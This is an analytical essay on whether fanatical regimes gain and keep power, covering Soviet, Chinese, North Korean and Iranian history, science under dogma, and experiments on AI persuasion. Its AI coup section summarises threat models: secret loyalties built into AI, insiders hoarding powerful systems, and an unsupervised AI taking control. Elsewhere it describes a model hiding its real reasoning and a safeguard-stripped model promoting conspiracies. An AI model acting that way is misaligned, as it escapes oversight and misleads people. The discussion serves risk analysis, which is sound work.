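By 1921 the Bolsheviks had beaten the Whites, crushed a revolt by sailors at Kronstadt and suppressed the rival socialist parties. The discipline for which they became famous came largely from the civil war. According to Levitsky and Way, the party was quarrelsome and loosely organized when it took power. Conviction explains why the Bolsheviks tried to rule alone and persisted, but not why such a small party had the chance to do so.

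Communists elsewhere had similar convictions and tried to seize power at nearly the same time, with less success. Finland's revolutionary government lasted less than three months in 1918, and Hungary's lasted about four in 1919. In Germany, where the state remained stronger, troops put down the Berlin rising of January 1919 within days.

### The groups that nobody remembers

Most extremist groups never come close to governing. Althaus and his co-authors observe that most fanatics who came to power did so through coups or revolutions, but this doesn't show how often fanatics succeed. If 1,000 extremist groups and 100 moderate ones try to take power, with success rates of 1 percent and 5 percent, ten extremist groups and five moderate ones will win. Someone who studied only the winners would see twice as many extremist groups as moderate ones, even though each extremist group was one-fifth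 as likely to succeed.

Intolerance is an obvious reason why fanatical movements fail. Fanatics tend to see moderates as cowards or accomplices of evil, and rival fanatics as even worse, so they struggle to build broad coalitions. Membership of the Ku Klux Klan has fallen from between 3 and 5 million in the 1920s to a few thousand today. Armed communist groups, which once had tens of thousands of fighters, have perhaps 5,000 to 15,000 left worldwide. Althaus and his co-authors give both examples and expect fanaticism to lose ground in the long run, partly because dogma is bad for science and technology. Still, a single success can outweigh hundreds of failures if the winner controls a large state for 74 years, as the Soviet communists did.

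### When machines replace followers

Everyone who has seized a country so far has needed other people's help. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove the need for such help. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the army later buys. Or a few insiders could keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use it for hacking, planning and weapons design until nobody could stop them.

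Demanding rules, promises of paradise and a shared siege mentality would then lose most of their value, and an ambitious cynic could seize power just as well as a fanatic. Althaus and his co-authors suggest that AI could make coups less violent, so that more kinds of people would consider attempting one, and that fanatics might be only somewhat more likely than others to try. They think fanatics would differ more from other plotters in what they did after taking power.

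That difference would also grow, because believers could no longer punish a leader for betraying the creed, and soldiers could no longer refuse to carry it out. The few people in control would probably come from the top of governments and AI companies, and a fanatic would first have to reach those positions by ordinary means. This makes a fanatical coup less likely than the history of revolutions suggests, but one fanatic who reached such a position could be enough to cause one.

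Devotion would still help in one case, when engineers secretly build a loyalty into an AI system. They would face the same danger as the militias Berman studied, because any one of them could expose the plan. A small group of true believers might keep the secret better than a group of opportunists.

Plotters who used AI to seize power would also have to trust it. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that they could not easily have humans supervise the AI at the same time, which would make it very easy for an AI with its own aims to take control instead. A fanatic who won this way might then lose the country to an AI whose aims had nothing to do with his creed or his enemies.

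## Whether dogmatic regimes can keep up in technology

Fanatics who gain power still need the technology to carry out their worst aims. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives the "epistemic penalty" of dogma as one reason for optimism. People who cannot question their beliefs do worse science and make worse decisions, so over time their countries fall behind more open ones. If the penalty is large and takes effect quickly, fanatical regimes will lose the competition for advanced AI before they can do much harm with it.

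A dogmatic regime can damage its country's technology by driving out talented people, banning true ideas, or punishing bad news so severely that its leaders stop hearing it.

### Expelling scientists

In 1933 the Nazis began dismissing Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities. Some departments lost many people and others lost none, so the effect can be measured. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Fabian Waldinger (2016) compared these losses with damage from Second World War bombing. Losing 10 percent of its human capital reduced a department's scientific output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varies), and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10 percent of its physical capital, such as buildings, reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and this effect did not last.

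The dismissals seem to have harmed students more than colleagues. In *Quality matters* (2010), Waldinger found that a one-standard-deviation improvement in a mathematics faculty raised a PhD student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points. But *Peer effects in science* (2011), his study of German physicists, chemists and mathematicians from 1925 to 1938, found no sign that scientists became less productive when they lost local colleagues, even very good ones. A regime that expels scientists therefore loses their work at once, but the effect on their students' work may not show for another ten or twenty years.

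A dogmatic regime's rivals may gain from the scientists it drives out. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, compared the research fields of chemists who fled to the United States with the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields.

These losses depended on whom the Nazis hated. A fanatical regime whose enemies included few scientists would lose less, and a regime can also stop people from leaving, as North Korea does.

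### Banning true ideas

The best-known case of a banned science is Soviet genetics. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko claimed that farmers could permanently change their crops by changing their growing conditions, for example by chilling the seeds. He rejected genetics as bourgeois, and Stalin backed him. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko told a meeting of the agricultural academy that the party's Central Committee had approved his report. The authorities then closed genetics laboratories and dismissed or demoted thousands of biologists. Genetics recovered its official standing only after Khrushchev fell in 1964, eleven years after Watson and Crick described the structure of DNA.

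Lysenko's doctrine set Soviet biology back by about a generation, but it did little harm to the fields that produced weapons, and the Soviet Union became a superpower in the same years.

Bénabou, Ticchi and Vindigni (2022), in *Forbidden Fruits*, explain more generally why a government might hold back science. They find that more religious countries, and more religious American states, have fewer patents per person, after accounting for the usual explanations of patenting. In their model, scientific discoveries raise productivity but sometimes undermine religious belief. The government can suppress a discovery or let it spread, and religious leaders can adapt their doctrine to it at some cost. The Catholic Church, for example, eventually adapted to the discovery that the Earth goes around the Sun, and allowed people to teach it from 1822.

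Countries in the model tend towards one of three patterns. In a "Western-European" country, science is free and religion declines. In an "American" one, science advances and religion adapts. In a "theocratic" one, the state suppresses threatening ideas, so religious leaders have no need to adapt and knowledge stagnates. A strongly theocratic country has an 80 percent chance of still being one a generation (25 years) later. At that rate, it has about a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴) of staying strongly theocratic for a century.

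A theocracy might therefore accept stagnation to protect its beliefs. But the patent figures don't show whether religion reduces innovation, and most religious people are not fanatics. The model also concerns discoveries that contradict doctrine, and few weapons do. For example, an engineer doesn't need a view on the age of the Earth to design a missile.

### Punishing bad news

During Mao's Great Leap Forward, officials who had promised enormous harvests reported them regardless of the actual yield. The state took grain based on these reports and left peasants to starve. When the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the policy in 1959, Mao removed him and continued it. Some of the disastrous farming methods, such as planting seedlings very close together, drew on Lysenko's ideas. Lysenko had based some of his claims on questionnaires from collective farms, whose managers had good reason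 to report success.

A ruler who punishes bad news can still find out whether his weapons work, because frightened officials can't fake a nuclear explosion as easily as they can fake a harvest. He may therefore be much better informed about his weapons than about the condition of his people.

### "Jewish physics" and the German bomb

Althaus and his co-authors write that Nazi Germany's nuclear program failed partly because the Nazis rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". Historians of the program give this claim little support.

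Some physicists did try to ban these theories. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates, called for an "Aryan physics" based on experiment and accused Jews of inventing abstract theories without regard for facts. According to Ball's *How 2 Pro-Nazi Nobelists Attacked Einstein's "Jewish Science"*, officials had mixed views of the idea and eventually ignored it.

The decisive fight was over Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, whom Stark attacked in the SS newspaper. Heisenberg appealed to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who had him investigated and cleared. According to Moment's *The Failure of Aryan Physics* (2024), a review of a book by the historian Mark Walker, Heisenberg's side won by arguing that Germans could use Einstein's physics while deploring his politics, and that someone else would have discovered relativity anyway. They also wrote Einstein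 out of the theory's history, which *Compromising with Hitler* (2024), a chapter of Walker's book, calls arguably Heisenberg's greatest compromise with Nazism.

Walker thinks the course of the war decided the outcome. In his account, the German and American projects achieved similar results until the summer of 1942. By then the German army had concluded that the research could not affect the war and had handed it to a civilian agency. The Americans then invested massively in factories and a weapons laboratory, while the war made research in Germany difficult and sometimes impossible.

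Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, argue instead that Germany never started a bomb program. It spent an estimated 10 million marks on nuclear research during the war, compared with 2 billion on the V-2 rocket. They think Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, and would have had a slim chance of building a few plutonium bombs only if it had begun a major effort by about mid-1940. At that time Germany had just defeated France and did not seem to need such a weapon.

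Expelling physicists may have hurt Germany more than attacking their theories did. Popp and colleagues think the most important thing the Germans lacked was a document like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, which explained in 1940 how an atomic bomb could work. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote it in Birmingham, apparently in a few days. Both had trained in the German scientific tradition, and Nazi persecution had kept them from returning to it. If they had been working in Berlin, the German army might have received their memorandum instead, though nobody can know whether it would have acted on it.

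Ideology did some damage in other ways. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, blames "politics, ideology and animosities" for holding back German work on an atomic bomb, but he thinks the chance of success was always remote. Fear of the regime may also have discouraged ambitious proposals. In a secretly recorded conversation after the war, Heisenberg said that he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" in 1942 to recommend that the government employ 120,000 men on the project (quoted in Walker, *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*). Sensible doubt about whether the project would work could explain his caution just as well.

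### Sparing physics and stealing the bomb

Stalin's government, which had suppressed genetics, tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, only four years after the United States. Althaus and his co-authors describe two ways fanatical regimes can keep up in technology despite their dogma, and the Soviets used both. They left a useful field mostly free of doctrine and stole technology from a more open society.

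Soviet ideologues attacked relativity and quantum mechanics as "idealist", meaning contrary to Marxist materialism. After Lysenko's victory they planned a conference for March 1949 that might have done to physics what he had done to biology, but the authorities canceled it. According to a well-known story, Lavrenty Beria, who ran the bomb project, asked its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, whether the theories were idealist. Kurchatov replied that giving them up would mean giving up the bomb. The story may be a legend, but the regime did treat physics differently from genetics, because it urgently wanted the bomb and could ignore the harm to its crops for years.

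Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had worked on the American bomb project and spied out of conviction, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the Americans dropped on Nagasaki. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two, but they still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium themselves. The stolen plans were valuable because the country had kept enough good physicists to use them, and in 1951 it tested an improved design of its own.

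North Korea has achieved something similar with far fewer resources. It acquired Soviet-designed Scud missiles, probably from Egypt, copied them and spent decades developing larger ones. In July 2017 it tested its first intercontinental missile, sixty years after the Soviet Union had done so. Althaus and his co-authors put its GDP at only $30 billion but estimate that it spends around a quarter of that on its military and nuclear program. An old-fashioned missile with a nuclear warhead can still destroy a city and deter an invasion.

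A fanatical regime can lead in a field it values. Nazi Germany built the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, using about 60,000 forced laborers and concentration camp inmates, a third of whom died. The rocket was too inaccurate to change the war, so it is better evidence of technical ability than of good judgment.

### Surveillance as a reason to innovate

An autocrat may also promote new technology because it helps him stay in power. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that local security agencies in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. The purchases seem to have reduced later unrest, since weather that would normally encourage it had less effect in places that had already bought more of the technology.

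The companies that sold it also became more innovative. Two years after its first security contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some were for commercial customers, and the company became three times as likely to start exporting. One likely reason is that software companies can reuse what they learn from government data. The researchers found no sign that other AI companies suffered.

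Beraja and colleagues describe the new products as mostly small inventions and do not claim that repression is the main source of China's success in AI. Facial recognition also poses little ideological difficulty because identifying a face does not contradict any doctrine, while a chatbot's answers about history or economics easily can.

### Who has advanced AI in late 2026

American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest public AI models at the end of 2026. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and are some months behind. The full gap is probably larger, because the leading American companies also have stronger models they have not released. Even so, the gap seems to have narrowed since mid-2024, when one estimate that Althaus and his co-authors cite put China about two years behind.

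They do not consider China's present government fanatical. They think it has replaced Mao's ideology with pragmatic technocracy, although it remains authoritarian and enforces ideological conformity. China's progress therefore shows that an authoritarian state can stay close to the lead in AI, but not that a fanatical one could.

Chinese models also provide some evidence about how much censorship reduces a model's general ability. Their developers have to make them follow the government's line on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. If this greatly weakened the models, they would probably be more than a few months behind, especially since American export controls have restricted their developers' access to the best chips. Avoiding a limited set of topics therefore seems to reduce general ability only a little.

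A fanatical regime might demand much more, such as a model that treats scripture or the party as infallible on every subject. Such a model could be as wrong about an enemy's strength as its owners are. Althaus and his co-authors suggest that the model might instead learn to express the official beliefs while secretly reasoning from evidence.

The three regimes that they do call clearly fanatical, in Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, control only about 0.5 percent of world GDP. American sanctions and export controls bar sales of advanced chips to Iran and North Korea, so these countries rely on smuggling or other suppliers. The Taliban have repeatedly cut off the internet in large parts of Afghanistan to "prevent immorality". None of the three is known to have trained an AI model close to the best.

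Restrictions on chips do not stop a regime from downloading an open-weight model. If it has enough hardware to run the model, it can use one that it could not have built. A shortage of chips would mainly limit how many copies the regime could run at once and whether it could train a better model.

### A stolen copy or a captured leader

A fanatical actor does not need to lead in AI if it can take over a leading company or country, or obtain a good enough copy of its technology. In 1933 the Nazis took over a country that was already at the forefront of physics and chemistry, and their twelve years in power were not long enough to destroy its scientific capacity. A fanatical faction that gained control of a leading AI company or its government would likewise begin with the best models, chips and engineers. It might use them before its dogma had done much damage to its technical capacity.

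How good a copy has to be depends on what its owner wants to do. A regime that wanted to torment people already in its power would need enough technology to do that and to keep other countries from intervening. North Korea can deter intervention with old weapons because a nuclear warhead remains dangerous even after an enemy builds a better one. Old AI might not work as well, because a more advanced AI might be able to break into it and disable it. If so, a lead of even a few months could protect the rest of the world from a regime with a stolen copy, though not if fanatics controlled the most advanced AI.

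## Whether revolutionary regimes moderate over generations

A fanatical regime that keeps its power and technology might still lose interest in its original aims. Many revolutionary governments have become milder with age, and some scholars have thought this almost inevitable. If they are right, the permanence premise is less likely to hold the longer a regime lasts, at least while humans run governments.

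### Why zeal might fade

Max Weber, the German sociologist, used "charisma" for the quality that makes followers treat a leader as having exceptional or even supernatural powers. This authority is personal, so it cannot directly survive the loss of the leader (*Routinization*, Encyclopedia of Religion and Society). A few disciples may live on gifts or plunder for years, but most people who serve a movement also eventually want salaries, families and secure positions. Over time, the leader's personal authority turns into offices with rules or a right inherited within a family, a process Weber called routinization.

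*The Anatomy of Revolution* (Brinton, 1938) compares the English, American, French and Russian revolutions and likens them to a fever. Moderates replace the old order, radicals push the moderates aside, and a period of terror follows. In France, the Terror ended in July 1794, when deputies who feared Robespierre overthrew him. After the terror, exiles come home, the new rulers start to enjoy their privileges, and crusades to free other nations turn into ordinary wars of conquest. Life does not necessarily improve, and the French poor probably suffered more in the winters after the Terror than during it.

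*The Deradicalization of Marxist Movements* (Tucker, 1967) examines how radical movements settle down in the world they had meant to transform. Robert Tucker, an American scholar of Soviet politics, thought that they soften without admitting it. In 1956 Nikita Khrushchev announced that wars were no longer inevitable and that communist and capitalist countries should coexist peacefully, but he still expected communism to win. In colloquial Russian, his phrase "We will bury you" meant only that communism would outlive capitalism. Tucker also quotes the political scientist John Kautsky, who suggested that the further Soviet policy moved away from world communism, the more the government needed to keep professing it.

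If that is right, fiery speeches are weak evidence of whether a regime is still radical. Conduct is better evidence, but a regime that has become cautious abroad may still be brutal to people under its control. The Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 harmed Hungarians even if, as Tucker thought, the reasons for it were probably mainly defensive.

These accounts and the later history of such regimes suggest five mechanisms:

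- Founders die, and their successors may not share their aims.
- Careerists replace believers, because a party that controls the best jobs attracts people who want jobs.
- Governing requires competence, so rulers have to promote experts and sometimes listen to them.
- The population tires of sacrifice.
- Insiders grow afraid of each other and stop settling their quarrels by killing.

### The Soviet Union after Lenin and after Stalin

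The Soviet regime first moderated under its founder, Lenin, who began letting peasants and small traders sell for profit in 1921. This New Economic Policy eased social tensions, but PONARS Eurasia's *Russia's Nationalist Consolidation* argues that it also undermined the government's ideological legitimacy. Lenin died in 1924, and by the end of the decade Stalin had abandoned the policy and begun forcing peasants onto collective farms.

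The worst peacetime violence in the Soviet Union came more than ten years after the revolution. Brinton accepted that the famine of the early 1930s did more harm than the years of civil war, but he regarded it as a relapse that lacked the revolution's early idealism. The Soviet police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, yet Brinton, writing in 1938, took Stalin's purges for the normal aftermath of a revolution that was calming down.

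Scholars still disagree about whether Stalin carried out Lenin's program or departed from it, and Tucker (1984) sets out both positions in *Stalinism vs Bolshevism*. If Stalin carried it out, the founder's zeal outlived him; if not, a regime can become more murderous even as it loses its original convictions.

Stalin's death in March 1953 changed the regime almost at once. Two months earlier, his government had accused a group of mostly Jewish doctors of plotting to murder Soviet leaders. His successors dropped the case within a month and released more than a million prisoners. They shot his former police chief, Lavrenty Beria, that December, but afterwards the losers of power struggles generally survived. After Khrushchev defeated Vyacheslav Molotov and Georgy Malenkov in 1957, he made Molotov ambassador to Mongolia and sent Malenkov to run a power station. Khrushchev's colleagues removed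 him in 1964 and gave him a pension.

Erik Hoffmann, in a survey of Soviet leaders from Khrushchev to Gorbachev, likewise notes that Khrushchev stopped using violence to settle disputes within the party. Self-preservation probably explains this better than a loss of faith, because everyone near Stalin had had reason to fear him. Khrushchev remained a believer. He promised in 1961 that the Soviet Union would largely achieve communism by 1980, and he closed thousands of churches. Repression therefore declined before zeal did. Zeal also faded under Leonid Brezhnev, but the police still locked dissidents in psychiatric hospitals.

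### China after Mao

Mao's China also became more extreme with age. The Great Leap Forward began nine years after the communists took power, and the Cultural Revolution after seventeen. In these years the Chinese party accused the Soviets of abandoning communist doctrine. Lowenthal recounts in *World Communism* that the party claimed Khrushchev's "wholesale negation of Stalin" had "opened the floodgates" to a general revision of it.

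China then went much further than Khrushchev had. Within a month of Mao's death in September 1976, his colleagues arrested his widow and her radical allies. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, began market reforms at the end of 1978. The party condemned the Cultural Revolution in 1981 but kept Mao's portrait over Tiananmen Square and his thought in its constitution, much as Tucker would have expected.

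Survey data suggest that many Chinese Communist Party members do not fully hold the official beliefs. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites a 2023 Pew Research Center analysis that found 40 percent of members believe in feng shui, the traditional art of arranging buildings and objects to bring good fortune. The party's materialist doctrine rejects such ideas, but people often hold inconsistent beliefs, and a member who consults a feng shui master may still be devoted to the party. Althaus and his co-authors guess that 5 to 25 percent of members are true believers. In a party of 100 million, that would be 5 to 25 million people, many times the membership of the Bolshevik party in 1917. They matter less than the Bolsheviks did because careerists surround them and the leadership has other priorities.

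Repression in China has continued even as revolutionary zeal has faded. In 1989 the army killed hundreds, perhaps thousands, of people to clear protesters from Beijing. Since 2017 the authorities have detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. A government can do such things to keep order and control, without hoping to transform humanity.

### North Korea under three Kims

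North Korea did not follow the Soviet and Chinese examples of moderation when Kim Il Sung died in 1994 or when his son Kim Jong Il died in 2011. Kim Jong Un had his uncle executed in 2013, and a 2020 law allows the death penalty for distributing South Korean films.

Weber's theory can accommodate this outcome, because he recognized inheritance as one way of routinizing charisma. But routinization then stabilizes a regime without making it milder. Khrushchev could denounce Stalin because his own position didn't depend on Stalin's infallibility. A grandson who rules because he is descended from a supposedly perfect founder can hardly admit that the founder was wrong. Reform would also invite comparison with South Korea, a richer alternative under another government.

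Exhaustion had some effect in North Korea. During the famine of the 1990s, people survived by trading in illegal markets, and the state came to tolerate many of them. The state also removed Marxism-Leninism from the constitution in 1992. This is nearly the reverse of Tucker's pattern, since the official doctrine changed but the treatment of opponents did not. Nobody knows how much sincere zeal remains, because pollsters cannot ask North Koreans what they think of their ruler.

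### Iran before and after the 2026 war

Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, drew on Brinton's book in his advice during the Iranian Revolution of 1979. For a time, Iran seemed to fit the theory. Ayatollah Khomeini's government executed thousands of political prisoners in 1988, the year it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq that Khomeini compared to drinking poison. After he died in 1989, his successors concentrated on rebuilding the economy, and in 1997 voters elected a reformist president, Mohammad Khatami, who allowed a freer press. Judges and security forces then closed newspapers and blocked most of his reforms.

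In January 2026 Iranian security forces killed thousands of people while crushing nationwide protests. A United Nations mission found that the crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, according to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026). The crackdown came before the war with the United States and Israel, so the war cannot explain it.

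The war began on February 28 with strikes that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and much of the senior leadership. About a week later the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the leader, appointed Khamenei's son Mojtaba, even though the revolution had overthrown a monarchy. Sleiman (2026) writes in *The Militant Republic of Iran* that commanders of the Revolutionary Guards, the regime's elite military force, reportedly pressed assembly members to choose Mojtaba and in some cases threatened their families.

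Mojtaba Khamenei can hardly rule through charisma in Weber's sense. He had never held a government post before his appointment, according to Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei*, and has not appeared in public since. Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, note that he did not even send a written message to his father's main funeral ceremonies. In July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) said a group of military, clerical and civilian figures was making the decisions. By December, Azizi (2026), in *Tehran Games*, thought Mojtaba was consolidating power.

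The war also returned members of the revolutionary generation to senior posts. In August Mojtaba chose Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Guards throughout the war with Iraq in the 1980s, to run the national security council. He gave the Basij, the Guards' volunteer street force, to Hossein Taeb, who led a crackdown on protesters in 2009. President Trump has called Iran's new leaders "very rational" and "not radicalized", but Sleiman considers them at least as aggressive and uncompromising as the men they replaced. Fortune's *After 6 months of war, hardliners consolidate power in Iran* (2026) reports that the new leaders also have little faith in any agreement with Trump, because the United States and Israel attacked Iran twice during talks. President Masoud Pezeshkian still favors a negotiated settlement.

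It is less clear what the war did to the regime's ideology. Mojtaba's written messages repeat his father's confrontational views, but The Week's *What is Iran's 'Third Republic'?* (2026) predicts a regime that is ideologically hollow but survivalist, paranoid and repressive. Rezaei's terms for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, set out on November 30, give that prediction some support. According to Azizi, they include the release of frozen assets, an end to the American naval blockade and an end to fighting across the region. A government without any ideology might make most of these demands too. Nine months is too short to judge, but so far the war has hardened the leadership without clearly making it more devout.

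### Comparing the four regimes

All four regimes have lasted at least 47 years, Iran's present age, so they can be compared at that point.

| Regime | Year 47 | Repression | Zeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1964 | Far below its peak | Fading, though Khrushchev still believed |
| China | 1996 | Far below its peak | Largely gone from economic policy |
| North Korea | 1995 | Severe | Leader cult intact, sincerity unknown |
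| Iran | 2026 | Severe, with thousands killed | Disputed |

Of the four regimes, two clearly moderated: the Soviet Union after 36 years and China after 29. In both, the worst peacetime violence came after the first decade. Iran moderated partially and then reversed course, while North Korea has not moderated after 78 years. A fanatical regime could therefore take a lifetime to moderate and commit its worst crimes in the meantime.

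This is a small and biased sample. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge regime before anyone could see whether they would moderate. The two regimes that moderated were both Marxist, and Marxist promises are about this world, so people can see them fail. Iran is the only religious regime of the four, though the argument's most worrying ideas about eternal punishment come mainly from religion.

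The Soviet Union and China moderated mostly from within. Their new leaders had suffered under Stalin or Mao, or had feared them, and no foreign power forced these leaders to empty the camps or free the markets. Outside pressure has had more effect on foreign policy. Fear of nuclear war gave Khrushchev a reason to drop the doctrine that war was inevitable, and military exhaustion led Khomeini to accept a ceasefire. In 2026, outside pressure seems to have strengthened Iran's hardliners.

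### Mortality and the need for other people

The Soviet and Chinese regimes began to moderate soon after Stalin and Mao died, and there is little reason to think they would have done so otherwise. If both men had ruled to the age of 100, Stalin would have been in power until 1978 and Mao until 1993. But a ruler's death makes moderation possible without ensuring it. Of the seven deaths of dominant rulers in the Soviet Union, China, North Korea and Iran (Lenin, Stalin, Mao, the first two Kims, Khomeini and Ali Khamenei), only those of Stalin, Mao and Khomeini led to a milder period within a few years.

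Careerists replace believers largely as one generation retires and another takes its jobs, so this change depends on mortality too. It also requires the regime to have jobs to fill. A ruler who needs engineers, police and tax collectors must recruit people who may not share his beliefs, and their expertise gives them some influence over him. Insiders' fear restrains a ruler only if they can remove him, as the French deputies removed Robespierre.

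Popular exhaustion has a similar effect. Lenin allowed private trade in 1921 because peasants were resisting the seizure of their grain and the sailors at Kronstadt had mutinied. Khomeini accepted a ceasefire with Iraq in 1988, when he needed soldiers and fewer Iranians were volunteering. Both men changed course within their lifetimes, without giving up their beliefs, because they could not continue without other people's cooperation.

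Life extension could remove the limit that death sets on how long a revolutionary generation holds power, and AI administration could remove the need for willing staff. Pressure from rival powers might continue despite both changes, but in these four cases it changed how regimes behaved towards other countries more than how they treated the people already under their control.

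## Whether AI assistants moderate or entrench fanatical beliefs

Beliefs can change through conversation as well as across generations, and people increasingly talk to AI assistants. An assistant might give a believer patient, well-informed counter-arguments that he would never hear from another person. That would weaken the refusal premise, which holds that fanatics do not revise their views. The assistant might instead flatter him, learn what he wants to hear and supply new reasons for what he already thinks. Experiments since 2024 show that AI can do both. They provide less evidence about what happens when people choose their own assistant, and few participants resembled fanatics.

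### Arguing with believers

The best-known evidence for moderation is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Some participants then discussed it for about eight minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to talk them out of the belief. Others discussed an unrelated topic with the same model. On a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), belief fell by 16.8 points more in the first group than in the second, and by 12.3 points more when the researchers repeated the experiment. Two months later the effect had not noticeably faded. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the AI's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

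In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the study, warned readers about errors in it, but the finding looks sound. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and still show a drop in belief of about 20 percent. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students reproduced the result in two experiments.

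*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why the conversations work by removing possible causes one at a time in experiments with 2,193 people. Warning participants that the AI would try to persuade them, presenting the exchange as a debate, and halving the length of the AI's replies made no clear difference. But when the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, and relied on stories and appeals to feeling, belief dropped by only 3.8 points instead of 10.9. Some people who seem closed to evidence may never have seen good evidence against their particular reasons for believing.

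A fanatic's certainty should still make him much harder to persuade. In one of these experiments, belief fell from about 80 to about 66. If we treat the ratings as probabilities, the conversation roughly halved the odds that the theory was true, from 4:1 to 2:1. Someone who was 99.9 percent sure would start at 999:1, and equally strong evidence would leave him 99.8 percent sure. He would need ten such conversations, each with new evidence, before he thought his belief more likely false than true. Someone who was completely certain would never change his mind, because halving infinite odds leaves them infinite.

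Real believers do not follow this arithmetic closely. The most convinced participants lost about as many points as the rest, so a rating near 100 may express enthusiasm more than certainty. Costello and colleagues also used a questionnaire that comes close to measuring dogmatism. In its most telling item, participants rate whether what they believe is more important than the evidence against it. Among people who scored fairly low on open-mindedness, the conversation still reduced belief by about 12 points. However, participants filled in the questionnaire 12 days after the conversation, and the researchers acknowledge that the most committed believers may not have taken part. In the 2024 study, belief fell by only 5.8 points among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview.

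*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes the fanatic as "essentially incorrigible" but adds that many fanatics are capable of eventual reform. Both statements can be true if few members of a fanatical movement fit the full definition. In that case, AI assistants might persuade many of the half-convinced members to moderate their views, leaving a smaller and more fanatical group.

### Antisemites and political opponents

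*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, comes closest to testing how AI affects beliefs that have driven fanatics to murder. The study recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one such theory, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Arguing with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced belief by 13.1 points more than discussing working from home did. About half of the change remained a month later, and the effect was weaker among the most antisemitic participants.

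The conversations did not improve attitudes to Jews overall. Among the 266 participants who had viewed Jews unfavorably, attitudes improved by about 7 points out of 100. But this group's average had started at roughly 29, so most of them presumably still disliked Jews.

Other researchers have tried to reduce hostility directly. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats and Republicans became less hostile to the other party after five minutes with a bot that played a typical member of it. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) also reports a benefit from bots that defy people's expectations of a party. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), a study of 527 Americans, warns that the results depend heavily on how researchers design the dialogue. Disliking the other party is also much less extreme than believing that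 its members deserve torment.

### Arguing for falsehoods

AI can plant false beliefs with the same method. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were each unsure about some conspiracy theory, and told an AI to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued for it. The ordinary version almost never refused to promote a theory and was about as persuasive.

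Truth had some advantages over falsehood. The AI moved 16 percent of people by at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, but only 7 percent when it argued for one. If a second conversation then corrected the AI's false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information also made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting theories, but it remained nearly as good at refuting them. However, a movement trying to spread its beliefs would have no reason to give its AI that instruction or arrange the second conversation.

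AI can also change political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about political issues drawn from a pool of 707. On average, the AI moved opinions 9.4 points towards the position it argued for, and between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point, which somewhat eases the concern that AI will persuade people by exploiting their personal weaknesses.

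Packing the conversation with facts was much more persuasive, but it made the claims less reliable. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. The falsehoods do not seem to explain the persuasion, since telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. People can seldom check claims in the middle of a conversation, so a long list of apparent facts may impress them whether or not it is true.

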